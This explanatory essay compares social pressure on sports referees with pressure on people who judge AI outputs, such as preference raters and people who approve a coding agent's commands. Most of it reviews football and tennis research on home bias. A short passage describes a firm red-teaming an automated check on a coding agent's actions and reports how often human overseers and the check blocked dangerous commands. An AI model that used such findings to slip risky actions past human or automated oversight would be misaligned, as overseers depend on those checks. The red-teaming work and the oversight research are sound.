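# Social Pressure on People Who Judge AI Outputs, with Evidence from Sports Officiating

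## What does a person judging AI outputs share with a referee?

Social pressure on a judge is influence from other people, such as a shouting crowd, a waiting client, or an employer who would prefer one answer, rather than from the merits of the case. Sports officials work under it all the time, and researchers have measured its effect on their decisions for decades, often by comparing those decisions with a known right answer. People who judge the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can face it too. Some score a model's answers for a company that will train the model on the scores, and others decide whether an AI system may go ahead with an action. Research on how pressure affects these people is newer and more limited, so the evidence from sport is useful to the extent that the two jobs are alike.

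### Wimbledon, 6 July 2025

In 2025 the Wimbledon tennis championships replaced their line judges with Hawk-Eye, a network of cameras that tracks the ball. If a ball lands out, a recorded voice calls "Out". If it lands in, there is no call and play goes on, as The Next Web's *British-built Hawk-Eye software goes dark during Wimbledon match* (2025) explains. The system is also silent when someone has switched it off, so silence doesn't always mean the ball was in.

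On Sunday 6 July the Russian player Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova played Sonay Kartal, who is British, on Centre Court. Pavlyuchenkova was serving at 4–4 in the first set and had a point for the game when a Kartal backhand landed clearly beyond the baseline, according to WTA's *Pavlyuchenkova overcomes Kartal to make Wimbledon quarters* (2025). No call came, but Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and picked up a phone. TNT Sports (2025) reported that the players waited about a minute while replays showed the ball well out. Helwerth then announced that the system had been unable to track the point and that the players would replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

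Helwerth had more power than he used. The rulebook, quoted in the BBC's *'Human error'*, gives the call to the chair umpire when the electronic system fails, and allows the point to be replayed only if the umpire cannot tell whether the ball was in or out. The players had no right to challenge, and the tournament did not use video replays. But Helwerth lacked information. Operators had mistakenly turned off the tracking on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game, and nobody had told him, according to the club's statement in Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off* (2025). Hawk-Eye missed three balls in that game, the first two of which Helwerth called himself.

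Accounts differ on why Helwerth did not call the third one. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said she assumed "he felt he had not seen it properly" (KSL, *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*, 2025). Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen the ball was out. She wondered whether it mattered that Kartal was local, and the BBC quotes her as saying he "probably was scared to take such a big decision". Kartal thought replaying the point was fairest, and the club said Helwerth had followed the established process.

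The two balls that Helwerth called himself landed on the server's side, so they were Kartal's shots and the calls went against the British player, which counts against favouritism. But neither of those calls can have ended the game, and the third call would have. A single incident cannot settle whether the umpire was unsure, cautious or intimidated. To find out whether pressure affects officials' decisions, researchers need many calls, some made under pressure and some not.

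### Who judges AI outputs

Bolton stressed that Hawk-Eye is not AI, but Helwerth's position is still familiar in AI oversight. A machine normally gave the answer, and he had to decide when to use his own judgement instead.

Raters are probably the largest organised group of people who judge AI outputs. Companies pay or ask them to score or compare outputs, usually to train or evaluate a model. Their work is used in preference training, best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version. Raters rank several outputs of a language model, and the developer combines the rankings if more than one person has judged the same output. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, and then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

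The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires no absolute labels, only pairs in the right order. Because the scores are fitted to the raters' choices, anything that biases those choices also biases the scores, which the language model learns from.

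Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now only one part of a model's training after the first stage, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check. AI systems supply a growing share of the judgements, and the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public. Developers who want human judgements commonly buy them from outside vendors. For example, The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

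Testers look for failures before a developer releases something. The developer often hires them, so they are roughly in the position of a referee hired by one of the clubs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company had Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, attack an automated check before letting the check approve most actions of its coding agent. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and kept another for the retest, so Anthropic could not tune the check to pass.

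An overseer is a person who can approve, correct or stop an AI system's output or action before or as it takes effect. The users of that coding agent were overseers because the agent asked their permission before it ran a command. They approved 97% of the requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the check the default, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

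Professionals who take advice from an AI system are also overseers. A doctor, for example, may accept or reject a suggested diagnosis while the patient watches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. This is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that one could have recognised as wrong. If the patient has also seen the AI's suggestion, the doctor may have a further reason to accept it.

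The same book sorts overseers by their distance from the decision. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The user who approves commands is in the loop, while Helwerth was on the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that effective overseers must both know what the system is doing and be able to intervene. Helwerth could intervene but lacked that knowledge.

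### Audience, deadline and status

Audience pressure arises when other people can see the verdict and react to it. Their reaction can influence a judge in two ways. The judge may treat it as information about what happened (cue use), for example by taking a roar from people with a better view as evidence that the ball was out. Or the judge may shift the verdict to please the audience or avoid its anger (approval-seeking).

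Deadline pressure arises when a verdict is due before the judge has finished weighing the evidence. It is strongest in live settings, where the judge must decide as events unfold and other people are present or waiting.

Status pressure comes from the standing or power of someone with a stake in the result. It covers status bias, where the judge favours a party because of its reputation, and host pressure, which comes from the organisation that hosts, employs or pays the judge.

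All of these were present on Centre Court. Helwerth had a crowd around him, two players waiting and a British player on one side of the net, at a British club's tournament. Wimbledon's *Officials cover more than 760 matches during The Championships* reports that most of the tournament's officials are British and that the chief umpire assigns and evaluates all of them each day. The case is a good illustration of these pressures but poor evidence of their effects, because nobody could tell which of them influenced his decision, if any did.

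Unlike referees, raters seldom work in front of a crowd, but deadlines and employers can put pressure on them. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper report on people who rate Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater at first had 30 minutes for each task, but later had only 15 to read, check and rate about 500 words. Another spoke only anonymously, for fear of reprisal. This testimony shows that the pressure exists in at least some workplaces, but not whether it changes the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain on raters is a plausible source of distortion, but concedes that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

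### Bias, random error and the decision threshold

Judges make mistakes even without pressure. A mistake is random if it could as easily have gone the other way. Judges are biased if their mistakes favor one side more often than the other.

Tennis has produced evidence of both. *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* analysed two years of challenges to line calls and found that uncertainty of less than 40 millimetres about where the ball bounced explained the vast majority. But UC Davis reported that a team led by the vision scientist David Whitney reviewed 4,457 points from Wimbledon 2007 and found 83 wrong calls. In 84% of them, a ball that had landed in was called out, whereas evenly balanced errors would have put the figure nearer half. Whitney had predicted this bias because people tend to see moving objects as further along their path than they are.

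Evidence of social pressure has to come from a comparison, such as the same kind of call for the home side and for the visitors, or with and without a crowd. Errors that tend in one direction are not enough by themselves, because eyesight can cause them even in an empty stadium.

In preference training, random errors by thousands of raters tend to cancel out, but the reward model learns a bias that raters share as if it were quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They attributed the inconsistency to people giving answers without holding real opinions, or forming opinions on the spot, so the result is not evidence of pressure.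 It does show how much a developer's choice of which raters to keep can affect the majority verdict.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a judge's sensitivity, which is how well they tell right from wrong cases, from their decision threshold, which is how sure they must be before making a given call. A count of mistakes mixes the two. A football assistant referee can flag a player who was onside (a false alarm) or fail to flag one who was offside (a miss). *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons* reports that professionals get 10 to 20% of offside judgements wrong on average. An assistant who decides to flag only when certain will raise fewer false alarms and miss more offsides, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

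The arithmetic is short. Let H be the share of bad cases that the judge catches and F the share of good cases that the judge wrongly stops. Z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is about 0.84. Sensitivity is then d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and the threshold is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. Suppose that an overseer reviews 200 commands from a coding agent, 100 of them dangerous and 100 harmless:

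| Invented situation | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with time | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Impatient colleague waiting | 63 | 9 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Tired | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0 |

When a colleague is waiting, the overseer can still tell a dangerous command from a harmless one but wants more proof before blocking anything. Seventeen more dangerous commands get through, but the number of correct decisions falls only from 160 to 154. The tired overseer keeps the same threshold for blocking but is worse at telling the two kinds of command apart.

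A high threshold is not in itself a fault. The International Tennis Federation's manual for officials (ITF, 2025) sets one in words, letting a chair umpire overrule a line judge only if the call was wrong "beyond any reasonable doubt". A threshold is unfair when it depends on who benefits. An official who needs less proof to penalise the visitors than the hosts is showing home bias, which means making decisions that favour the home side more than play on the field justifies.

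People who work with AI can shift their threshold without losing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendation lowered the threshold for declaring the theme present by 0.19 on the scale of c, and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no less affected. All the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles without an audience, so the study provides no direct evidence about pressure. But measuring only accuracy would have missed the shift, and could also miss one in a study of pressure.

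### The two jobs compared

| | Sports official | Rater of AI outputs | Overseer of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a known right answer? | Yes for line calls and offside; less so for discretionary calls, which the rules leave to the official's judgement | Sometimes; often only a preference | Often, but it may emerge only after the harm |
| Speed | Seconds | Minutes, often on a timer | Seconds for a command, longer for a diagnosis |
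| Publicity | Crowd, television, replays | Usually none beyond the employer | From none to a client in the room |
| Who pays? | League, federation or tournament | The developer, often through a contractor | Usually the organisation that uses the system |
| Can the judged party answer back? | Yes, on the spot | The model cannot; the developer can discard the rating or drop the rater | An agent can propose another action; a client or manager can object |

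The first row matters most for measurement because researchers can check a line call against a camera, but may have nothing to check a preference between two answers against. Lambert points out that a rater often just picks the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for a rater. The rater may stand in for the designers and try to answer as they would, may provide evidence about some fact or about what a community believes, or may have authority to settle the matter as one of a representative group of citizens. What counts as bias depends on the role. A rater who leans towards the employer's wishes is doing the job properly in the first role but spoiling the data in the other two.

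Another difference is that a tennis player can argue with the umpire at once, whereas a model doesn't argue with the rater during an ordinary comparison of two finished answers. The ITF manual forbids umpires to overrule a call in response to a player's protest, presumably because they might be tempted to. For raters, trouble can come from the developer or the contractor, so host pressure is the closer parallel and crowd pressure a distant one.

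The comparison between referees and people who judge AI outputs is an analogy that needs testing. It seems closest for people who oversee AI in live settings, where they decide quickly and in front of others, and weakest for a rater working alone at a screen. If crowds influence referees, that is a reason to suspect that being watched by a patient influences a doctor who is deciding whether to overrule an AI. Only experiments with doctors, or with people in a similar position, can confirm this.

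## Do home crowds bend referees' decisions?

Home sides win more football matches than visitors. In *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias*, Reade, Schreyer and Singleton report that home sides won 46% of matches and visitors 26% in seven French, Italian and Europe-wide club competitions between 2002 and 2020. Referees may not be the cause, since visiting players have travelled and know the ground less well, and a friendly crowd may lift the home players. To find out whether crowds influence officials, researchers therefore have to look at the officials' decisions as well as the scores, and they prefer decisions that players can't easily bring about.

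### Why added time is a good test

A football match has two halves of 45 minutes, and the clock keeps running when play stops. Since 1891 referees have been able to add time at the end of each half to make up for stoppages (Butler, Butler and Singleton, 2025, *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*). The laws of the game list what counts, including substitutions, injuries, time-wasting, cards and goal celebrations, but leave the total to the referee. In the last minute of the half, another official holds up a board showing the minimum added time the referee has decided on, though the referee may let play go on for longer.

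Added time is useful to researchers because they can measure it to the second and can usually tell which side it helps. A side that is one goal behind wants as much of it as possible, and its opponents want as little. An impartial referee should add the same time for the same stoppages whether the home side trails by a goal or leads by one, so if home sides regularly get more when they trail, referees are helping them. The test works only on averages over many matches, because nobody can say exactly how many seconds were right for a particular match.

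### Spain and Germany

*Favoritism under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) applied this test to two seasons of Spanish league football, 1994/95 and 1998/99. Referees added nearly two minutes more when the home side was one goal behind than when it was one goal ahead. *Social Pressure Influences Decisions of Individuals* (Dohmen, 2005), which repeated the test in Germany, gives the Spanish gap as about 113 seconds. Compared with drawn matches, Spanish referees lengthened matches in which the home side trailed and shortened those in which it led, as home supporters would want.

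Garicano and colleagues also found that the bias was larger in the season when a win was worth three points than in the season when it was worth two. That fits the idea of pressure from the crowd, because the leading side then loses more points if it concedes a late equaliser. The crowd itself seemed to matter too. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, by Békés, Borza and Fleck, summarises Garicano and colleagues as finding that the bias grew with attendance but was smaller when a larger share of the seats was filled. Garicano and colleagues took a nearly full stadium as a sign that many visiting supporters had come, which would make the noise less one-sided.

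Dohmen had much more data, from 3,519 matches over 12 seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, starting in 1992. (A revised version of his working paper appeared in a journal in 2008.) At the end of the match, German referees added 21 seconds more stoppage time when the home side was one goal behind than when it was one goal ahead. The gap stayed between 20 and 22 seconds when he adjusted for injuries treated on the pitch, substitutions, fouls, cards, the clubs and the referee. It was only five to eight seconds at the end of the first half, when the trailing side still had 45 minutes to recover.

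The German data matched only some of the Spanish results. German referees did not cut matches short when the home side led, and they added more time to those matches than to draws. They also ended goalless draws about ten seconds sooner than other draws, so they may partly have been prolonging exciting matches. The value of a win had no clear effect either. In 1994/95, the last German season with two points for a win, the gap in added time between matches where the home side trailed and those where it led was 43 seconds. The gap disappeared the next season, when a win was worth three points. Dohmen notes that other pairs of seasons would have given him the Spanish result. With only one season on each side of the change, a researcher can't separate the effect of the new rule from ordinary variation between seasons, and the Spanish study has the same problem.

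Dohmen also had something closer to a known right answer. Specialists at the company that kept the league's statistics watched recordings of goals and penalty decisions. They called a decision correct or wrong if they all agreed, and disputable if they did not.

| Referees' decisions in Germany | For the home side | For the visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Goals awarded that were correct | 95.1% | 96.0% |
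| Penalties awarded that were correct | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Clear penalties that the referee refused | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| Disputable penalties that the referee awarded | 28.7% | 20.3% |

Every row favours the home side. Home sides got about twice as many penalties as visitors, mostly because they attacked more, but attacking more can't explain why a larger share of their penalties was undeserved. These figures may be the best evidence of home bias in the older research, since they cover mistakes as well as totals.

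They don't show that the crowd caused it, though. To test that, Dohmen compared German stadiums with and without an athletics track between the stands and the pitch, since a track keeps spectators farther from the referee. His model puts the gap in added time at about a minute in stadiums without a track and about ten seconds in stadiums with one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the model has separate terms for how the gap changes with attendance and with the share of seats filled, so the one-minute figure strictly describes a match with no spectators. For 40,000 people filling 80% of the seats, the same coefficients give about 24 seconds without a track and 30 seconds with one. Dohmen says in a footnote that the difference between the two kinds of stadium disappears when he drops those terms.

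His results on penalties hold up better. When no running track separated the crowd from the pitch, referees were about 10% less likely to be right about a penalty they had awarded. But the extra mistakes did not necessarily favour the home side.

Dohmen also tried to estimate how many visiting supporters were present. When the two clubs' cities were less than 150 kilometres apart, so that visiting supporters could easily attend, the home bias was small and not statistically significant. This agrees with the Spanish finding about the make-up of the crowd. But among these neighbouring clubs, the bias was larger when the visitors were a popular club, which should have brought the most supporters. There were only 199 such matches, too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

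### What full stadiums cannot show

Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2007), in *Behavior under Social Pressure*, raise an objection that applies to all of these comparisons: the closeness of a match depends on how the teams have played it. A close match may produce more conflict, which takes up time. Comparing one-goal deficits with one-goal leads partly addresses this, since both kinds of match are close, but the teams may still play differently in each. When the home side is losing, it attacks, and the visitors may slow the game down. Referees may also be reluctant to blow the whistle in the middle of an attack, whichever side is attacking. Researchers can adjust for recorded factors, such as injuries and substitutions, but they have to assume that unrecorded ones don't affect the comparison.

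Big clubs have big crowds, but they are also richer and more successful, and their players are more famous. A referee who favoured big clubs and ignored the crowd would look, in this kind of data, like one who gave way to big crowds. Békés and colleagues found that the home club, the league, the season and the visitors' popularity together explained 75% of the variation in how full stadiums were. The evidence from running tracks has the same problem, since none of the top German clubs has a track.

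What researchers needed was the same clubs in the same stadiums with nobody watching.

### Empty stadiums

On 2 February 2007, supporters of the Sicilian clubs Catania and Palermo fought each other and the police, and a police officer was killed. The Italian government then began to enforce safety rules it had allowed clubs to ignore, and clubs whose stadiums fell short had to play home matches without spectators. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks compared 21 of these matches with the rest of the season in Italy's top two divisions. They left out Catania's home matches because the riot might have affected that club in other ways.

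Without a crowd, referees called 1.17 more fouls per match against the home side and 2.79 fewer against the visitors, a shift of 3.96 fouls against the home side. Yellow cards (cautions) fell by 0.5 per match for home sides and by 1.13 for visitors, a relative shift of 0.63 against the home side. Taking the difference between the two changes removes anything that affects both sides equally, so if everyone plays more calmly in a silent stadium, that alone does not count as bias.

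The method fails if the crowd's absence affects one team's play but not the other's. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks checked six measures of play: shots on target, shots off target, number of tackles, tackle success rate, passing accuracy and possession. They found no significant difference between home and visiting players in how any of these changed. But four of the six measures were available only for the top division, which had seven of the 21 matches. With so few matches, the checks could easily have missed a real difference.

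Reade and colleagues collected 160 matches played behind closed doors between 2002 and the start of the pandemic, often as punishment for racist abuse or violence by the clubs' supporters. For 97 of these, they found other matches between the same two clubs at the same ground within two calendar years. After adjusting for the strength of each side and the habits of the referee, they found that visitors received about 20% fewer yellow cards in an empty stadium, a drop of over a third of a card per match. The number for home sides did not change significantly.

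The fall in visitors' cards remained after every adjustment. The result for the gap between the two sides' cards was less consistent. The gap narrowed by 0.46 of a card in the simple comparison and by 0.35 after adjustment. When Reade and colleagues compared each fixture only with itself, the estimate was 0.23 and no longer statistically significant. Crowds banned for bad behaviour may also be more intimidating than most, so their absence could have a larger effect than that of an ordinary crowd.

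The pandemic removed that objection by emptying stadiums regardless of how anyone had behaved. *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,481 matches from the 2019/20 season in 17 countries, including 1,498 without spectators. It compared matches before and after the shutdown within that season, so changes in rules or refereeing instructions between seasons could not affect the comparison. The gap in yellow cards between home sides and visitors narrowed by about a third of a card, again because visitors received fewer. The study found no sign that the effect wore off as teams and referees got used to empty stadiums.

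But during the pandemic, leagues also allowed more substitutions and squeezed matches into a shorter period, and players may have avoided contact or lost fitness. Reade and colleagues excluded the pandemic from their main analysis for these reasons. One of the two studies has few matches and unusual crowds, while the other has many matches but in an unusual summer. Because their weaknesses differ, finding roughly the same change in cards in both is fairly good evidence that the change is real.

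Bryson and colleagues found that ordinary differences in attendance had no significant effect on the gap in cards, whereas having no spectators at all did. In the countries that soon let small crowds back in, the effect of an empty stadium was not significant either. If these results are right, a few thousand people may put nearly as much pressure on a referee as a full stadium, and crowd size matters less than Garicano and colleagues thought.

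Reade and colleagues counted 23 studies of sport without crowds during the pandemic that journals had published by September 2021, 21 of them on football. Nearly all found that home advantage fell in some way. They disagreed about whether match results changed or only the cards referees gave, and the changes differed between leagues. Benz and Lopez (2021), one of the more cautious studies, found that home advantage might even have grown in some leagues.

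### Offside calls

Assistant referees, who judge offside from the touchline, might also give way to a crowd. Wühr, Furley and colleagues (2025), in *A Home Advantage in Offside Decisions in German Professional Football (Soccer)*, examined 1,836 Bundesliga matches from 2014 to 2020. Home sides usually attack more, and a side that attacks more will be offside more often, so they divided the offside decisions against each side by its number of shots. If each side is called offside twice, but the home side has 16 shots and the visitors have 10, the home side's score is 0.125 and the visitors' is 0.2, which counts as an advantage for the home side.

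On this measure, home sides had an advantage that grew with the number of spectators. Wühr and colleagues compared 351 matches without spectators with 359 that had more than 30,000, and found no advantage in the matches without spectators. The introduction of video review made no difference to the advantage.

The researchers counted decisions rather than errors, so they don't know whether any of the flags were wrong. Dividing by shots may also create the pattern they were looking for. If home players shoot more when a crowd cheers them on, their score falls even if the assistants do nothing differently.

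Wühr and colleagues also suggest that the crowd may make home players harder to see. Many home supporters wear the club's colours, so home players stand out less against a full stand than visitors do. In an earlier laboratory experiment, people missed more offside positions when the forwards were harder to see against the background than the defenders were. An assistant referee who could not see home forwards clearly would miss more of their offsides, and this effect would disappear when the stand was empty. The crowd would then be biasing decisions without exerting social pressure.

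### The same 13 seconds without a crowd

The most serious challenge to the crowd explanation comes from added time, where the research began. Békés and colleagues assembled second-by-second records of 18,118 matches in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2011 to 2021. Of these, 2,102 were played in empty stadiums because of the pandemic. Like Garicano and colleagues, they kept only the matches with a one-goal difference after 90 minutes. They also removed matches with very long interruptions, which left 6,667.

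Their model can be written like this:

added time = β₁ × (home side trails) + β₂ × (empty stadium) + β₃ × (home side trails and stadium is empty) + adjustments

Here β₁ is the home bias in front of a crowd, and β₃ is the change in that bias when the crowd is missing. If the crowd caused all of the bias, β₃ would cancel β₁. The regression adjusts for how long the ball was out of play, the numbers of cards, substitutions, fouls and goals, and lasting differences between clubs and leagues. It also adjusts for how far up the pitch the losing side was passing, to account for referees who let an attack finish.

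With a crowd, referees gave 13.7 seconds more added time when the home side trailed by one goal than when it led by one. That is about 5% of the average of just over four minutes. In empty stadiums the gap was 1.0 second smaller, a difference that could easily be chance. All five leagues showed a home bias, and it did not change significantly in any of them when the crowds left.

Békés and colleagues go too far when they write that they can rule out the size of the crowd as the cause. The standard error of the one-second change, which measures its uncertainty, is 5.08 seconds, so the 95% range runs from a fall of about 11 seconds to a rise of about 9. A fall of 11 seconds would mean the crowd caused four-fifths of the bias. The result does make it unlikely that spectators in the stadium cause the whole bias, and the best single estimate is that they cause hardly any of it.

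They then asked which home sides benefited. For clubs that finished in the top six of their league the bias was 23 seconds, against 11 seconds for the others. It also depended on the opponent:

| Who is at home? | Estimated home bias in added time |
|---|---|
| The top club, against the bottom club | 29.5 seconds |
| Either of two clubs with the same rank | 14.3 seconds |
| The bottom club, against the top club | −1 second |

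The first and last rows come from a straight line fitted through all the matches, so they are less precise than they look. But the pattern was similar when Békés and colleagues replaced rank with income, the players' market value, or Elo ratings, which score a team on its past results.

Békés and colleagues conclude that the pressure comes from the host organisation. A referee often spends the whole day of the match on the home club's premises, where its staff look after him, and gifts are not unusual. Famous players and managers argue with him at close range. An error can bring heavy media coverage if it hurts a big club, but may pass without comment if it hurts a small one. They think the resulting bias is probably unconscious.

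Békés and colleagues also looked for signs of corruption. Big clubs have informal influence in UEFA, which runs the European club competitions, and refereeing in those competitions is the high point of a referee's career. If referees were helping big clubs in return for these appointments, the more biased referees should have received more of them. The researchers found no such link in 553 yearly records of individual referees.

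This account explains the older results quite well. When Békés and colleagues ran a version of the Spanish model on their own data, larger crowds again went with larger bias, as they had for Garicano and colleagues. If big clubs both attract large crowds and influence referees, the crowds will appear to be responsible. The account does not explain why the Spanish gap in the 1990s was so much larger. The choice of model is not the reason, since the Spanish model gave a gap of only about nine seconds on the new data. Békés and colleagues suggest that Spanish referees may have had less supervision then.

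The evidence that the host organisation influences referees is indirect, however. Nobody measured the hospitality, the gifts or the arguments. The comparison between strong and weak clubs also pools full and empty stadiums, and most of the matches had crowds. The last row of the table is hard to explain by hosting. When the bottom club receives the top club, the bottom club looks after the referee for the day, yet it gains nothing. Either small clubs are very poor hosts, or the visitors' fame offsets the effect of hosting. The second explanation would be status bias, which follows a club wherever it plays, rather than host pressure.

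If the home club, rather than the crowd, causes referees' bias, the football research is more relevant to raters, who seldom have an audience. Even then, the club hosts the referee but doesn't employ him, so it is more like the client of a contractor that employs raters than like the contractor itself.

### Why cards and added time can disagree

Visitors get fewer cards when the crowd is missing, and home sides get about the same favour in added time. Both findings can be true, because a card depends on the players as well as the referee. Roughly speaking,

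visitors' cards = rough challenges × share that the referee calls fouls × cards per foul

Players determine the number of rough challenges. The other two terms reflect the referee's judgement, though the last also depends on how bad the fouls were. An abusive crowd may provoke visiting players into worse tackles or angrier protests. If so, an empty stadium would reduce their cards even if the crowd had no effect on the referee. Békés and colleagues regard this as the main reason to distrust evidence from cards. They cite Caselli, Falco and Mattera (2022), who found that African players performed better in empty stadiums, so crowds do not affect all players alike.

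Reade and colleagues found that visitors committed about as many fouls without a crowd as with one, but received one card fewer for every 22 fouls. This suggests that referees became more lenient towards visitors. But the comparison included only 35 matches in empty stadiums, and when Reade and colleagues used all their matches with data on fouls, the two sides' cards per foul hardly differed from normal.

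A deeper difficulty with foul counts is that they include only the fouls for which the referee blows the whistle. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks treat the number of fouls as a measure of the referee's behaviour, while Reade and colleagues treat it as a measure of the players'. It depends on both, so it could stay the same even if both changed, because the changes could cancel out. In Germany, Endrich and Gesche (2020) found that referees in empty stadiums called about one more foul against the home side relative to the visitors. Discussing that result, Bryson and colleagues note that ten fouls normally lead to about one yellow card. One extra foul is far too little to explain the change in German cards, which was nearly half a card per match.

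Referees also make the two kinds of decision under different conditions. They show a card soon after a foul, while the crowd is still reacting. Added time builds up over 45 minutes from a list of recognised causes, and the referee announces a minimum before ending the half. Noise could plausibly influence cards more, and experiments in which referees judged filmed tackles with and without crowd noise are consistent with this. If so, crowds may particularly affect snap judgements, while a club's standing may affect decisions that a referee has time to think about, though nobody has tested this directly.

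### Basketball and the World Cup

Gong (2022) used basketball to avoid the problem of how players behave. He compared how often officials made incorrect calls against home and visiting players in the last two minutes of close games in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the North American professional league. Békés and colleagues report that empty arenas made no difference to home bias in his data, but Gong had found no home bias in full arenas either, so there was none to remove. His result is better evidence that NBA officials resist home pressure late in close games than that crowds have no influence on officials who don't resist it.

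Butler and colleagues took away the home side instead of the crowd. They timed both halves of every match at the 2022 men's World Cup and the 2024 European Championship, 115 matches in all. Apart from the host nations' own matches, neither team was at home. They describe the referee's choice as a problem of when to stop. Each further second brings the referee some benefit, b, such as the satisfaction of officiating on a great occasion. Playing on beyond the announced minimum also brings a growing cost from annoyed players and spectators, which they write as c × eᵗ after t seconds. If the referee discounts later benefits at a rate ρ, it pays to stop when

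b × e^(−ρt) = c × eᵗ, which gives t = ln(b/c) / (1 + ρ)

The referee should therefore play longer when the benefit is large compared with the drawback. Butler and colleagues expected this at the end of the second half, when the result is about to become final and stopping too early would look worse. Referees did add substantially more time to second halves than to first halves, even after adjustment for stoppages. At the World Cup, they also added more time when the score was close, but only in second halves. At the European Championship, a close score made no such difference.

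The study can't measure home bias, and nobody observed b or c, which are part of an explanation. It does show that added time depends on more than the stoppages, even among referees whom the organisers had picked as the best in the world. Butler and colleagues also found no evidence that referees played longer when the score went against pre-match expectations, though with 115 matches they could have missed a small effect. This result is relevant to the big clubs because referees might give a strong club extra time when it trails at home simply because the score is unexpected.

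### How much is the crowd's doing?

Referees slightly favour home sides in discretionary calls, a finding about as well established as any in this field. Researchers have found this bias in added time, cards and penalties, in several countries and over three decades. It is small, and its effect on results is smaller still. Dohmen counted about 0.05 goals per minute of added time, so an extra 20 seconds would produce a goal, for either side, in roughly one match in 60. Békés and colleagues estimate that the bias gives an influential club almost 0.4 extra points a season, but they multiply over all 38 matches. Only half of those are at home, and home sides trailed by exactly one goal in about one match in six. Counting only the home matches in which either side led by exactly one goal reduces the estimate to well under a tenth of a point.

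How much of referees' home bias comes from the crowd is still disputed. Evidence from cards suggests a substantial share, while evidence from added time suggests a slight one, though with a wide margin of error. It seems most likely that crowds have some influence on quick decisions such as cards, and that something else about playing at home, or about being a big club, explains much of the bias in added time.

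The matches played in empty stadiums still had millions of television viewers, and a big club has more of those viewers on its side than a small one. Rocha and colleagues (2013) found more bias in added time when a match in Brazil was televised, according to Reade and colleagues. If referees worry about viewers as well as spectators, some of what Békés and colleagues attribute to the host could be pressure from the television audience. A better test would be a match at a neutral ground where most of the crowd supports one side, because neither club would be the referee's host.

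## Why would an impartial official give way?

An official can favour the home side without wanting it to win. Crowd noise may change what the official believes happened (cue use), or the official may dread announcing an unpopular decision (approval-seeking). The stress of facing a hostile crowd may also impair the official's judgment. These explanations call for different remedies. Earplugs would help an official who mistakes noise for evidence, but not one who fears abuse after the match.

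### A model of a doubtful call

Suppose a referee thinks there is a probability p that a home player has committed an offence. A wrong call costs the referee a, and a missed offence costs b. Any call against the home side also costs an extra s in disapproval, even if the call is right. The expected cost of calling is then (1 − p)a + s, and the expected cost of letting play go on is pb, so the referee calls only if

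p > (a + s) / (a + b)

For illustration, if a = b = 1 and there is no disapproval, the threshold is 0.5. Raising s to 0.2 moves it to 0.6, which changes only the referee's decisions in doubtful cases between 0.5 and 0.6. If the crowd is equally angry whenever the referee ignores its appeals against a visitor, the threshold for penalising visitors falls to (a − s) / (a + b), or 0.4.

Giving way to the crowd reduces accuracy only slightly. If home players make 100 challenges, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, about ten will have p between 0.5 and 0.6. A referee whose estimates are right on average would penalise all ten without a crowd and be wrong about four or five times, but would let all ten go with a crowd and be wrong about five or six times. The crowd therefore adds about one mistake per 100 decisions, but all ten changed decisions help the home side.

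The disapproval could come from the host club rather than the crowd, and the club's disapproval may better explain the bias in added time. Officials may also have image concerns, meaning they worry about how a decision reflects on them.

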